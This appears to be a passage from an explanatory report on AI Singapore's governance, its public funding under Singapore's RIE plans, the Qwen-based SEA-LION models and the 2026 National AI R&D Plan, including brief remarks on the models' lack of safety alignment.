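AISG's published rules cover only some conflicts of interest. Under the 2020 grant terms, if a university's chief executive or director of research is also leading the funded project, someone else without a conflict must represent the university. The 2024 guidelines require applicants to declare their other grants, but include no rule for assessors with ties to an applicant or the applicant's university. AISG does not appear to have published a rule on when its chairman or directors must withdraw. It may have internal rules, and its staff may also be subject to NUS's.

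The NRF recently tightened its rules after the Auditor-General's Office, the state auditor, examined research grants under the RIE2025 plan. The auditor found that some reviewers' conflict-of-interest declarations lacked proper documentation, and that NRF officers who sat on the boards of research bodies had approved payments to those bodies. NRF and A*STAR said in their *Joint Statement in Response to Findings in AGO's Thematic Audit* (2025) that the auditor had found no systemic weakness in their controls.

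The NRF has since barred officers with such board seats from approving its payments. It is also changing its grants system so that reviewers must declare any conflicts of interest before they can assess a proposal. The new check on reviewers may not apply to AISG's grant calls, because the statement does not mention AISG, and AISG took applications for its S$5 million grants through its own website.

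## How public funding changed after the first S$150 million

The NRF's offer of up to S$150 million covered AISG's first five years, which ended in 2022. By then the government was announcing larger sums for AI. Most of that money was for the country as a whole, and the government does not appear to have published how much of it AISG received.

| Date | Amount | Budget plan | Purpose | For AISG? |
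|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before November 2021 | S$500 million | RIE2020 | "AI-related activities" | Partly; share unpublished |
| November 2021 | S$180 million | RIE2025 | Research, and joint work with industry | Unclear |
| 2022 | US$50 million | Unclear | Expanding AIAP; new NRF Fellowships for AI | Only the AIAP part |
| December 2023 | S$70 million | Unclear; the NRF pays | Language models for Southeast Asia | Shared with A*STAR |
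| 2024 | S$500 million | Unclear | Computing for the public and private sectors | No |
| October 2024 | S$120 million | Unclear; the NRF leads | AI for scientific research | No |
| January 2026 | Over S$1 billion | RIE2025 and RIE2030 | Public AI research and talent, 2025 to 2030 | Partly; share unpublished |
| October 2026 | S$150 million | Unclear | An AI platform for discovering materials | Unclear |

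*Singapore to invest over $779 million in public AI research through 2030* (Yong, 2026) reported the S$500 million for computing, which is separate from the earlier S$500 million for AI-related activities. The newest commitment is S$150 million, the same as the original maximum for AISG. It funds Marvel-AI, a planned platform for finding new materials for use in areas such as energy and chemicals, according to *Singapore invests S$150 million in AI-driven materials discovery* (Cher, 2026).

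Some of these sums probably overlap, so adding them together could count the same money twice. AISG's first S$150 million was money for AI under RIE2020, so the S$500 million very likely includes it. In its May 2026 update to the national AI strategy, the Singapore government gave the AI for Science programme as an example of its research plans straight after describing the S$1 billion. It did not specify whether the S$1 billion includes the programme's S$120 million.

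### Did S$500 million go through AI Singapore?

In November 2021, MDDI said the government had committed the S$500 million to "AI-related activities" under RIE2020. In January 2026, Yong wrote for Reuters that Singapore had committed more than S$500 million to AI research and development "through AI Singapore". If AISG had received all of it, its budget would have been more than three times the original S$150 million ceiling.

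The sum was most likely a national total. According to EDB's *About S$500 million invested in AI innovation in last 5 years*, Josephine Teo, the minister responsible for digital policy, said in June 2023 that the government had invested a similar amount, about S$500 million, in AI research and development over five years, and did not tie the money to AISG. The Star's *Singapore to invest RM3.3bil over five years to boost AI public research* (2026), a reprint from the Straits Times, also treats the sum as national funding.

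Yong's wording may still have some basis, because AISG awards grants to universities and so part of the national research budget passes through it. But distributing some of the S$500 million is very different from receiving all of it.

The national figures also differ slightly between sources. MDDI put the whole S$500 million under RIE2020 and a further S$180 million under RIE2025, while The Star gives a total of "over $500 million" for 2019 to 2023 under both plans. One figure may cover money promised and the other money spent, or "AI-related activities" may cover more than research.

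*Powering Up AI Research in Singapore* (ETHOS, 2025), an article by two directors, one at MDDI and one at the NRF, is the best official statement on AISG's own funding. It says that both RIE2020 and RIE2025 supported AISG, which confirms that funding continued after the first plan, but it gives no amount. Neither the NRF nor MDDI appears to have published a figure, in Parliament or elsewhere.

AISG may have received some of the S$180 million announced in 2021. MDDI said the money would support basic research on topics such as privacy-preserving AI, applied research in fields such as healthcare and education, and collaborations between researchers and industry. AISG's original pillars covered all three kinds of work, but other public bodies did such work too.

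The US$50 million from 2022 is easier to connect to AISG because part of it went to AIAP. MDDI did not tell Parliament how much of the money AIAP received.

### SEA-LION and the move to building models

Before SEA-LION, short for Southeast Asian Languages in One Network, AISG mostly funded other people's research or built systems for individual companies. With SEA-LION, it began developing its own models, and it has kept releasing new versions. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, the technical notes for a May 2026 version, lists 41 team members.

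SEA-LION is meant to serve languages that large AI companies have neglected. Southeast Asia has more than a thousand languages, but developers train the leading models mostly on text in a few widely spoken ones, so those models may misunderstand local dialects and customs. The government wanted a base model that understood the region and that others could adapt. Tan (2025) said in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* that SEA-LION was not trying to compete with the world's most advanced models.

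AISG had already released a first SEA-LION model, trained on 11 of the region's languages, before the larger National Multimodal Large Language Model Programme began. IMDA, AISG and A*STAR launched the programme on 4 December 2023, according to A*STAR's *Singapore pioneers S$70m flagship AI initiative* (2023). Multimodal models can handle more than text, such as speech or images. The budget was S$70 million over two years, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to channel US$52 million into building capacities*, and IMDA's *National Multimodal LLM Programme* names the NRF as the funder.

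Yong linked all S$70 million to SEA-LION, but Tan described SEA-LION as one of two model families in the programme. The other is A*STAR's MERaLiON, which works with spoken language. The government does not appear to have published how AI Singapore and A*STAR divided the money.

#### Building on Alibaba's Qwen

AISG now saves money and computing power by starting from models that large companies have already trained. The version of SEA-LION it released in October 2025 uses Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that Alibaba had trained Qwen3-32B on 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). SEA-LION's training added another 100 billion tokens in Southeast Asian languages, about 0.3 per cent of the original amount. Alibaba provided technical support, while AISG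 supplied regional data and evaluated the result.

The May 2026 version also started from a Qwen model. AISG adapted it partly through distillation, training it to imitate a larger Qwen model with 397 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). AISG focused on Burmese, Filipino, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese.

This is a sensible use of a limited budget, since S$70 million shared between two organisations would cover little of the cost of training a leading model from scratch. It also makes AISG dependent on foreign companies. AISG can keep using the Qwen models it has downloaded, but how much it can improve SEA-LION will depend partly on what those companies release next. Besides Alibaba, the government lists Google, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and the Swiss AI Initiative as partners, and Google DeepMind is working with AISG on SEA-LION versions that use Google's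 models.

According to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba's Qwen Powers AI Singapore's latest LLM* (2025), the Qwen-based version ranked first on SEA-HELM, a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages. The ranking covered only open-source models with fewer than 200 billion parameters, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Singapore taps Alibaba Cloud to power Sea-Lion model*. AISG did the evaluation itself, so an independent evaluation would be stronger evidence.

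#### Use and safety

By May 2026, organisations in healthcare, education, finance and the public sector had deployed SEA-LION more than 60 times, according to the Singapore government. The best-known user is GoTo, an Indonesian technology company that built its own model on SEA-LION. GoTo uses this model, Sahabat-AI, to help its Gojek app understand Indonesian better. GoTo's choice is good evidence that SEA-LION is useful, because the company could have chosen another open model. The total is harder to interpret because the government did not say what it counted as a deployment or how many people used each one.

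AISG states that the May 2026 version of the model "has not been aligned for safety" and that AISG did not test how it responds to prompts designed to make it misbehave. AISG advises these users to do their own safety training. The underlying Qwen model may already have had some, but AISG does not vouch for it.

Open-source developers often give such warnings, and a hospital and a shopping app need different safeguards. But a small organisation that chooses SEA-LION because it cannot build its own model may also be unable to make SEA-LION safe. AISG has funded work on this problem elsewhere. By early 2025 it was running a global competition with Singapore's Cybersecurity Research Programme Office, in which teams developed defences against attacks on language models.

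### The National AI Research and Development Plan

The largest commitment so far came on 24 January 2026, when Josephine Teo launched the updated National AI Research and Development (NAIRD) Plan. The plan provides more than S$1 billion from 2025 to 2030, according to MDDI's *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026). That averages more than S$200 million a year, several times the S$30 million a year that AISG could receive at first, but the money is for public AI research throughout Singapore.

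The NAIRD Plan is a small part of Singapore's research spending. The NRF puts the RIE2030 budget at S$37 billion over five years from April 2026. The plan's S$1 billion would be about 3 per cent of that budget if it all came from RIE2030, but some of it comes from RIE2025.

The plan has three parts: fundamental research, applied research and talent.

#### Fundamental research and the new centres

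The government will set up AI Research Centres of Excellence in public research institutions to do fundamental research. In Teo (2026), *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week*, the minister said the centres would work on "long-term, difficult questions" and should share their discoveries openly. Singapore already had more than 60 AI Centres of Excellence, but companies run those to develop and apply AI in their own businesses. The Star reports that there will be fewer research centres, each with more money.

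The centres have four priorities:

- Resource-efficient AI, which needs less computing power and data.
- Responsible AI.
- Emerging methods, such as models that act with some independence.
- General-purpose AI, which can handle many tasks across different fields.

Teo made the most detailed case for the first. Singapore has one of the region's densest concentrations of data centres and is making room for up to 50 per cent more capacity, while aiming for net-zero emissions by 2050. More efficient AI would make it easier to reconcile that growth with the emissions target.

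The NRF had already identified responsible AI as a priority before the plan, in a review of the country's AI research in 2021 and 2022. Sources differ on what it covers. The Star describes it as designing systems that guard against malicious uses, such as producing harmful content. The two officials writing in ETHOS were more concerned with attacks on AI models and the difficulty of seeing how models reach their decisions.

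A centre that followed the first description might mostly build filters, while one that followed the second would need to research how models work. Teo also mentioned a 2025 conference in Singapore where international experts agreed on priorities for AI safety research, so the government may be using "responsible AI" in a broad sense. It has not announced how much of the S$1 billion is for responsible AI.

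In May 2026 the government still described the centres as planned, and it does not appear to have named any hosts since.

#### Applied research and talent

The applied part is meant to turn research into working systems in industries such as manufacturing and healthcare. The government wants more AI engineers and researchers who are "bilingual", meaning skilled in both AI and another field. Teo said Singapore had good foundations for this, including AISG's 100 Experiments and SEA-LION.

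AI for Science has a similar aim. The NRF leads the programme, which funds AI researchers to work with scientists in other fields and will help them obtain data and computing power, according to MDDI's *Further S$120M investment in "AI for Science"* (2024). NRF (2026) announced the first eight projects in June 2026.

The talent part covers everyone from school students to university faculty. It includes training for the International Olympiad in AI, more scholarships, and a scheme for leading overseas researchers to work with colleagues in Singapore. Nine researchers had joined that scheme by May 2026.

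#### AI Singapore's place in the plan

Teo called the plan a collaboration between the NRF and her ministry, and AISG does not run it. AISG's clearest role is in training. Mothership (2026) reports that the government will use some of the money to expand the AI Singapore PhD Fellowship, along with a programme of accelerated master's degrees.

AISG could also take part in the research centres. The centres will be in the country's public research institutes, and the government counts AISG as one of these but has not named it as a host. MDDI asked Christian Wolfrum to strengthen AISG's role in the plan, which suggests that the role was still developing in July 2026.

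### What researchers think of the funding

Verstappen (2025) interviewed academics, industry leaders and policy professionals for *Singapore's AI Ecosystem*, a December 2025 study for the Dutch government's Netherlands Enterprise Agency. The AI researchers said that government funding was substantial, transparent and relatively easy to obtain, with little paperwork. One participant described the government's long-term plan as "a direction, rather than steering".

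These comments are encouraging, but they are about government funding in general, and researchers who failed to win grants may disagree. AISG's own record is less smooth, given the delay over its S$5 million grants.

Verstappen's interviewees also named three constraints, one of which was data. Singapore wants AI that suits its mix of cultures, but large datasets for that purpose are scarce. AISG collects regional data for SEA-LION and publishes datasets that other developers can use, which should help.

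Another was computing power. Singapore has little land for data centres, and its tropical climate makes them harder and more expensive to cool. The government has since added capacity with Aspire 2B, a national supercomputer launched in June 2026 that has the country's largest cluster of advanced Nvidia chips. Koh (2026) reported in *Singapore launches new AI supercomputer to boost climate, healthcare research* that about 9,000 public researchers would be able to use it. Its planned uses include chatbots that understand Asian languages.

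The third constraint, salaries, will be harder to remove. Large technology companies pay AI specialists much more than universities can, so universities struggle to recruit and keep academic staff. The NAIRD Plan will fund more scholarships and clearer career paths, but scholarships do not close the pay gap that graduates face afterwards. The visiting professorships let overseas researchers contribute without giving up their jobs abroad. The government is also encouraging technology companies to open research laboratories in Singapore, which gives researchers a reason to stay but adds to the competition for university staff.
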